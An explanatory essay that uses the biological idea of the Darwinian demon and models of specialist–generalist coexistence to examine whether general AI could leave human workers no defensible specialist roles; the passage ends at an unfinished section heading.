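# Darwinian demons and whether general AI escapes the trade-offs that let specialists persist

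## What is a Darwinian demon, and why ask whether AI could be one?

A Darwinian demon is a hypothetical organism that maximises every component of fitness at once because nothing constrains it. Fitness is, roughly, success in leaving descendants, and its components are whatever adds to that success, such as early breeding, large broods and long survival. *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) describes the extreme case as a creature that matures at birth, lives forever and produces young at an infinitely high rate. Its copies would immediately fill the universe. Since no creature has done this, something must constrain real organisms, and biologists use the demon as a thought experiment to work out what.

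Their usual answer is the trade-off, a constraint under which getting better at one thing makes an organism worse at another. Uchmanski (2006) describes it as the rule that you can't get something for nothing, so an animal with more offspring usually has a higher risk of dying. Bliard, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade‐offs*, explain the rule by limited energy. As long as an individual's energy intake stays the same, any energy it uses for reproduction is unavailable for growth or upkeep. They argue that without trade-offs, selection would push all these traits to their maximum together, producing Darwinian demons.

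Trade-offs also help explain why there are so many kinds of organism, each good at a few things. People specialize too, and until recently no machine was good at more than one or two things. An AI system that its developers can enlarge, copy and adapt might be good at nearly everything people do. If that breadth involved no trade-offs, the system might displace people from their occupations as a Darwinian demon would displace other species.

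### The history of the phrase

Biologists usually credit the phrase "Darwinian demon" to the ecologist Richard Law. His 1979 paper, "Optimal life histories under age-specific predation", examined how an organism should spread its reproduction over its life when predators take some ages more than others. Bliard and colleagues still cited Law for the phrase in 2024.

"Darwinian demon" has a second meaning. Leimar (2001), in *Evolutionary Change and Darwinian Demons*, does not cite Law's 1979 paper and presents the name as an analogy with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that defeats the second law of thermodynamics by sorting fast gas molecules from slow ones. Leimar's demon chooses exactly which mutations appear but has no control over the natural selection that follows. He concludes that it could steer evolution almost anywhere. One mutation often changes several traits, so the demon can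 combine a change that selection would reject with one that it favours. The value of a trait also shifts as the rest of the population changes, so there are few trait combinations where a population gets stuck. In Leimar's example of a tree with two traits, crown size and trunk height, random mutation brings the population to one combination and keeps it close by. The demon can lead it to almost any other combination through small steps, each favoured by selection.

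An engineer who chooses which changes to try on an AI model somewhat resembles Leimar's demon. But the argument about AI and work depends on the idea of the unconstrained organism, which is what "Darwinian demon" means from here on.

In his popular 2005 book *Demons in Eden*, the plant ecologist Jonathan Silvertown shifted the question from the life of one organism to the diversity of species. He asks why no single super-plant has taken over if selection favours the individual that leaves the most offspring. He also asks whether humans, as the greatest threat to other species, have become the demon. Whitfield's review of the book, *Tactical moves in a floral dance*, highlights Silvertown's visit to Florida, where invading plants have almost entirely displaced the native ones in many places. Freedom from natural enemies seems to be one reason for the invaders' success. The invaders show what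 happens locally when a species escapes one of the constraints on it, though they are not Darwinian demons.

### Specialists, generalists and exclusion

A population's niche is the set of conditions and resources on which it can maintain itself. The goldfinch, a European garden bird, is a specialist, meaning that it does well on a narrow range of foods. Its fine, pointed bill reaches seeds deep in the heads of thistles and teasels. The house sparrow, found in the same gardens, is a generalist, which does tolerably on a wide range. It cracks grain with its stout bill and also eats buds, insects and crumbs. The sparrow gets less seed from a teasel than the goldfinch does, and this shortfall on the specialist's own food is the cost of generalism. It results from a trade-off in bill shape, since a bill slim enough to probe a teasel is poor at cracking wheat.

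Now suppose a sparrow appears that probes teasels slightly better than a goldfinch and has lost none of its other skills, and that the supply of teasel seed limits the number of goldfinches. The new sparrows eat so much of the seed that goldfinches can no longer raise enough young to replace their dead, and the goldfinches disappear. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion.

This can happen even if the winner is nothing like a demon. In Kokko's example, an environment holds at most two million individuals. Two types begin with a million each, and one leaves 1.7 descendants for every one that the other leaves. After one round they number 1,259,260 and 740,740, so the total is unchanged. If the rounds continue, the weaker type is bound to die out before long, although it is as capable as it was before its rival arrived. Once only the winners remain, each one on average just replaces itself,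 so someone who began observing then would see no sign of their advantage.

Real communities rarely end up with one winner. Nadja Kath, Ursula Gaedke and a colleague at the University of Potsdam combined 21 years of samples of phytoplankton (microscopic drifting algae) from Lake Constance with published measurements of each species' traits. The colleague's article, *About Darwinian Demons, varying winners and lost losers in phytoplankton*, reports that fast-growing species were poorly defended against the tiny animals that graze on them, while well-defended species grew slowly. No species was good at both. None was bad at both either, probably because others had outcompeted any that were. As grazing grew heavier from early spring to summer, the advantage shifted towards the better-defended, slower-growing species. A trade-off predicts this absence of demons, but direct evidence for trade-offs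 in nature is surprisingly scarce, according to the article. A trade-off also doesn't guarantee that a specialist survives, which depends on further conditions such as how steep the trade-off is and how much the environment varies.

### Duckweed and ant queens

A few real organisms come close enough to the demon to be compared with it. Duckweeds are tiny floating plants that grow on ponds. *Darwin‐Wallace Demons* (Kutschera and Niklas, 2014) compared the yearly growth of various green algae and land plants with their body mass, and found that duckweeds grow faster for their size than any other flowering plant yet measured. Kutschera and Niklas still conclude that such demons cannot exist under real conditions. They think the idea is useful in the same way as the Hardy–Weinberg law, which describes a population on which no evolutionary force acts and so gives geneticists a baseline for real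 ones. Fast growth for a given mass is also only part of what a demon would need. Duckweeds need still water, light and nutrients, and the size of the pond limits how far they can spread.

Ant queens come close to being Darwinian demons in other ways. In most animals, heavy reproduction shortens life, but ant queens lay eggs for years and far outlive their workers. Queens that lay more tend to live longer, and forcing queens to lay more in experiments did not shorten their lives.

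Ant queens fall short of the demon both early and late in life. *Terminal Investment*, a paper on how ant queens' reproduction changes with age, points out that a young queen builds up a colony of non-breeding workers before she produces new queens and males. Those workers then shield her from outside dangers. In *Late-life fitness gains and reproductive death in Cardiocondyla obscurior ants*, Jaimes-Nino, Heinze and colleagues (2022) followed 99 colonies of one small ant species throughout the queens' lives. Gene activity in old queens past their peak showed massive pathology while they were still fertile, and they died soon afterwards. Part of a queen's apparent exemption also seems to come from considering her without her workers, who bear much of the burden of her long and fertile life by taking the risks and giving up breeding.

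### Scaling, copying and fine-tuning

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that determine the output for a given input. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers on a body of data until the outputs improve. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models, which in practice means chips and the hours they run.

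Scaling means increasing a model's size, its training data or the compute used to train it. Copying means duplicating the finished parameters on another machine, so the copy immediately has everything the original learned in training. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data or tasks, such as a few thousand insurance claims and experienced assessors' decisions on them. Developers train a general model for a wide range of tasks, and train or adapt a specialised model for a narrow domain.

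AI resembles the demon in that a copied model needs no time to mature and a stored file does not age. But it cannot reproduce without limit, because every running copy needs compute, much as every animal needs food. The comparison also leaves out the property that matters most for people's work, which is being good at every *task*. A competitor with that property would threaten specialists, but Law's demon is defined by perfect survival and reproduction. Whether copying and long storage would make an AI good at every task is a separate question.

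### The argument

Put together, these ideas yield an argument with four premises.

1. Specialists persist because generalists pay for their breadth.
2. A competitor that pays nothing for its breadth excludes the specialists.
3. Scaling, copying and fine-tuning remove that payment for AI.
4. The roles that people still have are specialist roles.

The conclusion is that no human role is defensible. A defensible role is work that people can keep, at pay that supports them, even when others are free to use AI for it. A translator has a defensible role if her clients could switch to AI tomorrow but enough of them stay for her to earn a living. If the law forbids them to switch, her role is protected rather than defensible, and it lasts as long as the law does. If she goes on translating poems in the evenings for nothing, she has an occupation in one sense, and no one can take it from her, but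 it isn't a defensible role because it doesn't support her.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the three operations would support in different ways. Scaling would give a model enough capacity that gaining one ability need not weaken another. Fine-tuning would let it match any specialist that was still better in its own field. Copying would let a developer fine-tune a separate copy for each trade, so the one that handles insurance claims need not be good at anything else. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, offers support for the premise by arguing that a general learning system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, argues instead that no intelligence is truly general and that even human intelligence is highly specialised.

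The first two premises come from ecology and apply only loosely to work. Goldfinches and sparrows compete for seed, while workers and AI systems compete for customers, who may care who does the work. A species that loses its niche is gone, but a person who loses a role can look for another. The fourth premise is meant to rule out that option, because if every remaining role is a specialist role, there is no safe one to move to. Rejecting any of the four premises blocks this argument, though its conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

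Whether specialists can persist alongside general AI depends largely on why AI is still bad at some things. Some weaknesses may reflect a trade-off, where getting better at one thing makes the system worse at another. Others are only delays, which more data, compute or engineering could remove without loss elsewhere. Suppose a model misreads handwritten Welsh. If training on a few million more pages of Welsh fixes the problem and the model still reads French as well as before, the weakness was a delay, and someone who read Welsh for a living was protected for only a few years. If every gain in Welsh reduces accuracy in French, and no further work can prevent that, the weakness is a trade-off, and there may be lasting room for a reader who knows only Welsh.

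Biologists face a similar question about organisms. Young (2018), in *The role of telomeres in the mechanisms and evolution of life-history trade-offs*, separates absolute constraints, which follow from the laws of physics, from mechanistic ones, which come from the genetic and bodily machinery an organism inherited. The need to divide limited resources among growth, reproduction and repair is absolute. A mechanistic constraint is more like a delay, because a different design might not have it. The parallel with AI is loose, because evolution has to build on what it inherited and engineers can sometimes start again. Young adds that it is unclear how much each constraint matters in real life histories, and biologists have studied the subject for decades. A single test score cannot show whether an AI model's weakness is a trade-off or a delay. That takes a second measurement, made after someone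 has added data or compute, that covers the model's other abilities as well as the weak one.

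## When can specialists survive beside a generalist?

The first two premises of the argument are that specialists persist because generalists face a trade-off for their breadth, and that a competitor without this trade-off excludes the specialists. Both go back to the early 1960s, when the ecologist Richard Levins asked why every species isn't a flexible generalist, given that nearly every organism meets a variety of foods, hosts and weather. He answered that adapting to several environments must involve some trade-off, and he worked out when it is strong enough to matter. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, place his work among the earliest theory on the subject.

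### Weak and strong trade-offs

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) explains the idea with two habitats. Each type of organism has a level of success in each habitat, measured by the number of offspring it leaves. If every individual meets both habitats many times during its life, its overall success is the average of its success in each, weighted by how common each habitat is.

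Suppose a specialist scores 1 in its own habitat and 0 in the other, and habitat 1 makes up 60% of the environment. The habitat 1 specialist then averages 0.6. Selection favours a generalist that scores 0.7 in both habitats, but if the generalist scores only 0.4 in both, selection favours specialising on the more common habitat. If habitat 1 makes up 80% of the environment, its specialist averages 0.8 and beats even the better generalist.

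Both generalists face a trade-off, since neither can match a specialist at home, but only one of them is bad enough for specialists to win at 60%. What matters is how much an organism loses by compromising. Under a weak trade-off, an organism halfway between two specialists is more than half as good as each of them on its own ground. Under a strong one it is less than half as good. (Many papers use "convex" and "concave" instead, and not always in the same sense. Levins's convex case favours generalists, while Ehrlich (2017) uses "convex" for trade-offs in which a compromise is expensive.)

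Levins expected a weak trade-off where the two habitats differ little compared with the range of conditions that one individual tolerates, and a strong one where they differ more. *The Ecological Niche*, a set of lecture slides, gives a 1960s example of lizards that hunt ants. If the ants are all of similar size, a generalist with a medium jaw wins. If they are of very different sizes, the specialists win. Michigan State University describes lemurs in Madagascar, some with guts too short to digest leaf fibre and others with guts so long that fruit ferments inside them and makes them ill. A lemur with a medium-length gut would probably do badly on both foods.

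Variation over time changes the result. If one generation lives entirely in habitat 1 and another entirely in habitat 2, long-run growth depends on the product of the scores, so one disastrous generation can undo several good ones. Suppose a specialist scores 1 in its good years and 0.1 in its bad ones, while a generalist scores 0.4 every year. Over one good year and one bad year, the specialist scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the generalist 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, although the specialist has the higher average. A population that always had equal numbers of both kinds of specialist would score 0.55 every year, or about 0.30 over the two years, which is more than either type scores alone. Under a strong trade-off, Levins therefore expected one specialist where habitats vary in space and a mixture of types where they vary in time.

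Levins knew that the model was crude, so he compared it with others that simplified different things. In one, every type had the same total ability to divide among many environments, and ability in one environment was useless in the others. The best strategy was still to put all of it into the most common environment when conditions varied in space, and to spread it out when they varied in time. Levins trusted results that held across different models because "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." *Evolutionary Adaptation in Heterogeneous and Changing Environments* (Chaturvedi and Chatterjee, 2025) applies his method to a case in which one of two environments slowly changes.

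Its main gap is that each type has a fixed score, however many competitors it has. Real organisms deplete their food as they multiply, which changes the prospects of every other organism that eats it.

### The break-even level

In a simple model, microbes in a tank of sugar solution multiply at a rate R − m, where R is the amount of sugar in the water and m is the share of microbes that dies or washes out each day. If m is 0.1, the microbes increase whenever R is above 0.1, and they eat more, which brings the sugar down. When R falls below 0.1, they dwindle and the sugar recovers. The sugar therefore settles at 0.1, the lowest level at which the population can replace its losses. Ecologists call this the break-even level and write it R*.

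If we add a strain that gets a quarter more growth from the same sugar, it multiplies at 1.25R − 0.1 and breaks even at a sugar level of 0.08. It keeps increasing until the sugar falls to that level, where the original strain shrinks by 2% a day, halving about every 35 days until none are left. The original strain dies out from lack of food, without being attacked, roughly as falling pay can drive a worker out of a trade that no longer covers her rent.

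In 1982, the ecologist David Tilman built a theory of competition on the rule that when two consumers eat nothing but the same resource, the one that can reduce it to the lowest level wins. Later models still follow this rule, including the one in *Competition and Predation in Simple Food Webs* (HilleRisLambers and Dieckmann, 2003). The lowest level a consumer can reach is its break-even level, where its growth just balances its losses. In the simplest version of the microbial model in *Species matter for predicting the functioning of evolving microbial communities* (Barraclough, 2019), this level equals the loss rate divided by the product of the microbe's food-processing speed and the growth it gets from each unit of food. A microbe can therefore win by processing food faster, getting more growth from each unit, or dying less often.

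With a single food and steady conditions, the rule leaves one survivor. Specialists and generalists need at least two foods.

### One generalist against two specialists

Call the foods A and B, and let R_A and R_B be the amounts of each that are available. There are three competitors, and all of them lose a share m of their number per unit of time:

- specialist A grows at R_A − m
- specialist B grows at R_B − m
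- the generalist grows at g(R_A + R_B) − m

The number g is the generalist's skill on each food relative to that food's specialist. If g is 0.8, the generalist is 80% as good as each specialist on that specialist's food, so its penalty for generalism is 20%. Without consumers, food A would rise towards a ceiling S_A and food B towards S_B. Both foods refill at the same rate r, closing a fixed fraction of the gap below the ceiling in each unit of time.

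Suppose the generalist has the place to itself, with a population G. Its numbers hold steady when g(R_A + R_B) = m, so the two foods together settle at m/g. To find how much of this is food A, set the refilling of A equal to the eating of A:

r(S_A − R_A) = gG·R_A, which gives R_A = rS_A/(r + gG).

The same equation for food B gives R_B = rS_B/(r + gG). Both amounts are the ceiling multiplied by the same fraction, so the generalist leaves the foods in the proportions in which they were supplied. Food A makes up S_A/(S_A + S_B) of what remains, and its amount is

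R_A = (m/g) × S_A/(S_A + S_B).

A few individuals of specialist A now arrive. They increase only if R_A is greater than m. The m on each side cancels, and the condition becomes

S_A/(S_A + S_B) > g.

Specialist A can establish itself only if its food makes up a larger share of the total supply than g. This condition does not depend on the loss rate or the total amount of food, provided there is enough to support the competitors.

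If g is below one half and both specialists are present, the generalist dies out and both specialists stay, even if one food is much scarcer than the other. The specialists hold each food at m, so the generalist grows at 2gm − m, which is negative. If g is above one half, the generalist can always enter a community of two specialists, and the condition on shares then determines which specialists, if any, remain. The table gives the outcomes for m = 0.1.

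| Generalist's relative skill (g) | Amount of each food left by a lone generalist, equal supplies | Survivors with equal supplies | Share of supply that a specialist needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.125 | Both specialists | No minimum share |
| 0.6 | 0.083 | Generalist only | Over 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.063 | Generalist only | Over 80% |
| 1.0 | 0.050 | Generalist only | None is enough |

At g = 0.8 and equal supplies, a lone generalist leaves 0.063 of each food, less than the 0.1 each specialist needs. If food A made up 85% of the supply, the generalist would leave 0.106 of it, enough for specialist A to get in. The two would then coexist, with food A at 0.1 and food B at 0.025, far below what specialist B needs. At g = 1 or more, no specialist survives, because its food's share of the supply would have to exceed g, and a share can't exceed 100%.

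Premise 2 therefore holds in this model, since a generalist with no penalty for its breadth excludes both specialists. But a generalist with a 20% or even 45% penalty also excludes them, so it doesn't have to be a Darwinian demon, or even match either specialist at anything. It wins because food B keeps it alive while it eats food A down to a level at which specialist A starves. Barraclough found the same effect when one substrate was more profitable than the other. Growth on the more profitable substrate sustained more of the enzyme for the poorer substrate than a specialist on the poorer substrate could have sustained.

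The threshold of one half comes from having two foods. With n foods in equal supply, the same steps give a threshold of 1/n, so a generalist that could use ten foods would exclude ten specialists once it was more than a tenth as good as each of them. This is less alarming for anyone competing with a general AI model than it looks, because the calculation lets the generalist gather from every food at once. A worker can't translate and keep accounts at the same time, and a chip running a model for one customer isn't running it for another.

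An organism that divides its effort equally between two foods has g = 0.5 and ties with the specialists. In the basic version of Barraclough's model, each microbe has a fixed total of enzyme, and one that splits it equally between two substrates grows half as fast on each as a specialist would. With equal supplies, two species can coexist if one puts slightly more than half of its enzyme into the first substrate and the other slightly less than half. If the first substrate makes up 80% of the inflow, his formula moves the dividing line to about 0.8. Barraclough then added a parameter that penalises generalism, set so that splitting the enzyme equally gave a quarter of the specialist's rate on each substrate. Species that had converged under the simple split now evolved towards different substrates. He notes that four laboratory studies of microbes evolving together fit this stronger trade-off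 better, though other experiments fit the simple split. Biologists disagree about how often trade-offs are found when they are measured.

Visher and Boots report the same dividing line for parasites. In models with two kinds of host, specialists evolve when a generalist is less than half as fit as the specialist on either host. They make an exception for hosts that have no specialist yet, where a mediocre generalist can do well, though probably only until a specialist evolves.

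### Specialists that miss their own habitat

The specialists in the two-food model never waste time on the wrong food, but *Evolution Restricts the Coexistence of Specialists and Generalists* (Egas, Dieckmann and Sabelis, 2004) models animals that sometimes choose the wrong habitat. If specialising changed only the number of animals that a habitat could support, specialists could always establish themselves among generalists. An extreme specialist would die at once in the wrong habitat, so it never chose to live there. If specialising also changed how fast animals reproduced, the wrong habitat harmed specialists without killing them at once. They then chose it too often, and in many settings they couldn't establish themselves.

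Egas and colleagues also studied how a community of two specialists and one generalist could form. Such a community was stable in many cases, but small evolutionary steps usually couldn't produce it. The generalist had to arrive from elsewhere or appear through an unusually large mutation. So a stable mixture of specialists and generalists doesn't prove that specialists could have entered after the generalist was established.

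Visher and Boots describe a way for specialists to survive without any trade-off. If each generation lives in only one environment, selection acts only on the abilities needed there. A generalist might start out as good as the specialist in every environment, but harmful mutations accumulate in the abilities it isn't using, and helpful ones spread more slowly. Premise 1 can therefore be true of a species in which getting better at one thing makes nothing else worse. This route is a poor guide to AI because a stored model does not mutate between uses.

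### A simulation with adjustable trade-offs

Researchers can remove trade-offs from a computer simulation to see what happens, which no one can do in a lake. Østman, Lin and Adami (2014), in *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes*, simulated 1,000 organisms that reproduced by copying themselves and lived on nine foods. Any food could replace any other, and there was no geography, so no organism could escape competition by moving away. Each organism had a separate ability, from 0 to 1, to use each food. At every step the program replaced 1% of the population with offspring of the survivors, and fitter survivors were more likely to reproduce. Each ability had a 5% chance of mutating in each offspring. Of these mutations, 70% destroyed the ability and the rest raised or lowered it by 0.1.

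The trade-off was a penalty on total intake. One part grew with the level of each ability, and the other grew with the number of foods an organism could use. After 40,000 steps, the researchers switched mutation off and let the remaining types compete until none could displace another. They called the survivors ecotypes, meaning types that live on different combinations of foods.

When food was scarce, stronger penalties left more ecotypes. Over 20 runs, the mildest penalty left an average of 2.75, the middle one 4.25 and the most severe 8.85, nearly one specialist per food. With no penalty, about two types remained, and in much longer runs one eventually replaced the other. When food was a hundred times more plentiful, even the most severe penalty left only 1.2 types on average, because well-fed organisms gain little by avoiding each other's food. With 100 organisms instead of 1,000, chance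 outweighed selection and the most severe penalty left 1.4 types.

Østman and colleagues conclude that trade-offs are sufficient to drive specialisation, but their own control runs suggest that destructive mutations caused much of it. Without those mutations, the most severe penalty left only 2.5 types on average at the same food supply, and the organisms kept 91% of their possible abilities. The formula for the penalty helps to explain this. When all nine foods are equally common, an organism with full ability on every food scores 9/100, or 0.090, and a perfect specialist on one food scores 1/12, or 0.083, so breadth keeps a slight advantage. But an organism that loses one of its nine abilities scores 8/89, only about 0.1% less than one with all nine, and in a population of 1,000 that difference is almost too small for selection to act on. The severe penalty probably removed most of the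 advantage of breadth, and mutation then destroyed the abilities. This is more like the decay of unused abilities in generalists than the trade-off in a lemur's gut.

The researchers also traced the ancestry of the four types that survived one run. At step 15 an organism gained the ability to use two more foods, and its descendants took over the whole population. They ate so much of those two foods that the advantage soon shrank. At step 40 one line of descendants became able to use a third new food and would have eliminated its relatives, but at step 67 the relatives became able to use a food that the first line couldn't. From then on each line had something to live on that the other didn't exhaust, which required both mutations.

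Stronger trade-offs don't always help more species survive. HilleRisLambers and Dieckmann modelled two consumers that must divide their effort between eating a shared resource and eating each other. They could coexist under the widest range of conditions when the trade-off was of intermediate strength. When it was weak, whichever consumer arrived first could often become numerous enough to keep the other out. When it was very strong, consumers that did some of both got too little energy from either. In the researchers' example of a strong trade-off, a consumer that splits its effort evenly has only 3% of its full ability at each activity.

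### Arriving first

A species can also survive by reaching places that a better competitor has not reached yet. Ecologists have used versions of a model since the 1970s in which the landscape consists of many small sites, each with room for one species. The stronger competitor sends out colonists at a rate c1 from each site it holds, and its local populations die out at a rate m. If it holds a fraction p of the sites, it gains sites at a rate c1·p(1 − p) and loses them at a rate m·p. Gains and losses balance when p = 1 − m/c1, so a fraction m/c1 of the sites stays empty.

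The weaker competitor can settle only on empty sites, and it loses a site as soon as the stronger one arrives there. Its colonists set out at a rate c2, and a fraction m/c1 of them land on empty ground. It loses sites at a rate m through local extinction and at a rate c1·p, which equals c1 − m, through takeovers. The two losses add up to c1. It can therefore spread from small numbers only if c2 × m/c1 is greater than c1, or

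c2 > c1²/m.

Let the death rate m be 0.1. If the stronger competitor colonises at a rate of 0.2, half of the sites are empty and the weaker one needs a rate above 0.4. If the stronger competitor's rate doubles to 0.4, only a quarter of the sites are empty and takeovers come faster, so the weaker one needs a rate above 1.6. Doubling the stronger competitor's rate therefore quadruples the rate the weaker one needs, which matters for any competitor that becomes easy to copy.

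The result also depends on the stronger competitor taking over every site it reaches. If occupied sites were safe from takeover, the species with the higher colonisation rate would exclude the other, regardless of which was the stronger competitor.

Someone who studies a single pond can't see trade-offs of this kind. In a 2004 review, Jamie Kneitel and Jonathan Chase therefore sorted trade-offs by the scale at which they act. Within one place, species may divide up the food, or one may compete better while another withstands predators better, as with the fast-growing and the well-defended algae of Lake Constance. Across a region, a species that loses in every pond may persist because it reaches new ponds sooner. A species that seems to be a demon in one pond may be very bad at reaching the next.

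Trade-offs between stages of life can also let competitors coexist. Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in or on other insects, which their larvae then eat. Biologists modelled such insects with life histories that varied continuously, so that an improvement in one trait meant a loss in another. A wasp whose larvae win fights inside the host might, for instance, live a shorter adult life. Several species could then share one host, and the trade-offs produced the gaps between them. Theorists had often assumed that competitors for a single host species needed to differ by some minimum amount to coexist, but the model did not need that assumption. The rule of one survivor per food fails here because the wasps compete at more than one stage of life, though a wasp that was best at every stage would still exclude the rest.

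### Overlap and advantage

The ecologist Peter Chesson found a condition that covers many of these cases. It uses two quantities. Niche overlap measures how much two species limit each other compared with how much each limits its own numbers. It is 0 if they don't affect each other, and 1 if a rival is, on balance, as harmful as a member of one's own species. The fitness ratio measures how much better one species is as a competitor overall. Two species can coexist if

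overlap < fitness ratio < 1/overlap.

Suppose each individual does one unit of harm to its own species and 0.8 to the other. The overlap is then 0.8, and the species can coexist as long as neither is more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fit as the other. With an overlap of 0.5, they can coexist even if one is up to twice as fit, but with an overlap of 0.95, the advantage can be only about 5%. If the overlap is complete, any advantage leads to exclusion.

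A generalist that improves can thus hurt a specialist in two ways. It may do the specialist's work better, which raises the fitness ratio, or take up more of that work, which raises the overlap. A specialist facing a rival ten times as fit could survive only if the overlap were below 0.1, which means living almost entirely on something the rival hardly uses.

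## Are biological trade-offs hard limits?

Models of coexistence assume a trade-off. In nature, researchers have to find and measure it, and an apparent trade-off may be a weakness that the organism could lose without getting worse at anything else. Telling the two apart requires knowing what causes the weakness.

### Four causes

*Why expect trade-offs in ecology and evolution?* (2011), a post on the blog of the ecology journal *Oikos*, gives four usual explanations for trade-offs. The simplest is allocation, the division of a limited budget of energy, materials or time. Another is that a mutation that improves one function often damages a different one, which geneticists call antagonistic pleiotropy. According to the post, this still leaves unexplained why mutations have such side effects.

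Unused abilities can also decay, as sight has in cave fish. The remaining explanation is that physical law prevents any system from working at its highest rate and highest efficiency at once. This is why powerful car engines use more fuel, and why some organisms live fast and waste energy while others live slowly and conserve it.

More energy would loosen an allocation trade-off, because a plant with twice as much can grow more thorns and more seeds. It would not separate a single mutation's good effects from its bad ones, since that requires further mutations or a different design. Nor would it restore the cave fish's eyes, because selection preserves good eyesight only where fish need to see. Physical limits hold whatever the energy budget, but a large budget can make them matter less, just as a driver with free petrol can choose a powerful engine and ignore its consumption.

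Garland, Downs and Ives list six causes of trade-offs, some of which overlap, in *Trade-offs (and constraints) in organismal biology*. One cause they add is a hormone that acts on many parts of the body. High testosterone, for instance, can build muscle and bone but can also bring more parasites and less care for the young. They also stress the difference between what an organism cannot do and what it does not do, since a pattern of gains and losses alone doesn't establish a trade-off. Even a fixed budget creates no trade-off while the organism has some of it to spare. For example, an animal that is active by day near the equator has about 12 hours of light. If it needs far fewer to feed itself, it can feed for longer without neglecting its nest.

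A trade-off can be partly an artefact of how the data are recorded. Biologists often record the kinds of fibre in a muscle as percentages, which must add up to 100, so a lizard with a larger share of one kind has a smaller combined share of the others by definition. Garland and his co-authors show this by turning three unrelated columns of random numbers into percentages, which creates the same kind of relationship among them.

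### Survivors that look constrained

Organisms can also appear to face a trade-off when nothing constrains them. The Oikos post adapts this argument from one the economist Nick Rowe made about economics. Suppose that fast growth and good defence both help an alga, and that chance alone determines how fast each type grows and how well it defends itself. Five types might score as follows, out of ten.

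| Type | Growth | Defence | Result of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | Survives |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | Survives |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | Survives |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | Vanishes, since type 2 is better at both |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Vanishes, since every other type is better at both |

Across all five types, growth and defence are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. After types 4 and 5 disappear, the correlation among the remaining three is −0.95. Someone who samples the pond then will find that better growth always goes with worse defence, and may conclude that an alga can't be good at both. But the scores were random, and a new type could score 8 on each.

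The one exception is a type that is best at both, say with 10 for growth and 9 for defence. It would displace the other five, and for these two traits it is the Darwinian demon. Random variation seldom produces such a type, even where nothing prevents it. If the two scores are random and independent, the fastest grower among n types is also the best defended with probability 1/n, which is 20% for five types and 1% for a hundred. With three such traits, the probability that one of five types is best at all three is 1 in 25.

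Rees Kassen, a biologist who wrote to the blog, pointed out that the argument works equally well if the two scores measure success in two environments. Types that do badly in both vanish, so the survivors seem to trade success in one for success in the other. He also noted that such trade-offs are less common and weaker than biologists tend to expect. According to the post, migration may be one reason, since it can keep inferior types in a place where competition would otherwise remove them.

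Rowe's argument weakens one inference about the algae of Lake Constance, where 21 years of samples turned up no species that was good at both growth and defence. *About Darwinian Demons, varying winners and lost losers in phytoplankton* treats the diversity of nature as indirect evidence of constraints, because a demon would have driven the other species out. But for the same reason, a lake full of species can't contain a long-established demon, so the diversity shows that no demon has taken over there but leaves open whether one could arise. The samples are better evidence that the trade-off, whatever its origin, predicts which species do well. The species lay along a curve on which a compromise between growth and defence sacrificed little of either. In that case, theory predicts that species with middling defence and fairly fast growth should dominate, and they did.

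### Big houses and big cars

Competition can create the appearance of a trade-off, and differences in resources between organisms can hide a real one. In 1986, the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong analysed this second problem by separating acquisition, the amount of resources an organism obtains, from allocation, the way it divides them among uses. The usual analogy is with families buying houses and cars. Among families with the same income, those that spend more on their houses have less to spend on their cars. Across a whole town, though, families with more expensive houses tend to have more expensive cars, because rich families spend more on both.

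How much inequality does it take to hide the trade-off? Let a family have a budget A and spend a share B of it on housing, so that the house gets BA and the car gets (1 − B)A. If budgets and shares vary independently, the covariance of the two amounts, which is positive when they tend to rise together, is

b(1 − b)V_A − V_B(a² + V_A).

Here a and b are the average budget and the average share, and V_A and V_B are their variances. Differences in budget raise the covariance, and differences in share lower it. If families spend half of their budget on housing on average, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the covariance becomes positive once the standard deviation of budgets exceeds about 20% of the average budget. A modest spread in budgets can thus hide a trade-off that every family faces.

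The same happens when some animals are better fed than others. The better-fed animals have more young and also live longer, so an observer comparing them with hungry animals sees no trade-off between reproduction and lifespan. Garland and his co-authors report that trade-offs often appear only in harsh conditions, such as cold winters and droughts, or at the extremes, as among exceptional athletes. Visher and Boots similarly suggest that plentiful food in laboratories may hide the trade-offs researchers are looking for.

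An animal might take more feeding trips without shortening any of them by using time it would have spent looking for mates, but then the trade-off is between feeding and mating instead. The trade-off goes away when the total budget grows. Adding compute to an AI model counts as acquisition because it increases that total.

### The human budget

Humans increased their total energy budget. According to *The energy allocation trade-offs underlying life history traits in hypometabolic strepsirhines*, primates in general use about half as much energy as other placental mammals of similar mass, and their slow lives probably evolved in relation to this small budget.

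The human brain takes a large share of such an energy budget. According to *From fossils to mind*, average brain volume in the genus *Homo* grew from about 600 cubic centimetres to 1,350. An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses 20% of daily energy, and a child's can use more than 60% of the body's resting energy. If early humans had kept an ape's energy budget, a larger brain would have left less energy for other things, such as growth, upkeep or reproduction.

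*The aorta in humans and African great apes* attributes the human combination of energy-demanding traits to a larger energy budget than that of the great apes. The researchers compared the width of the aorta where it leaves the heart, as a stand-in for the amount of blood the heart pumps each minute. After adjustment for body mass, the aorta was wider in humans than in chimpanzees and gorillas. The heart's output and total energy use also follow almost identical courses over a human life. Aorta width is indirect evidence about energy use, but the result fits the idea that humans can support a large brain along with their other energy-demanding traits because they take in and use more energy.

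People also share food, which relaxes the trade-off for an individual even when the group has no more food in total. A nursing mother can eat what others have gathered, so she has less need to choose between finding food and looking after her child. An ant queen benefits similarly from her workers.

The larger budget is still finite. *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance* found that mental and physical performance still compete in humans, though brain function was relatively well preserved. Humans have therefore relaxed their trade-offs without becoming Darwinian demons.

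### Bacteria that lived on glucose

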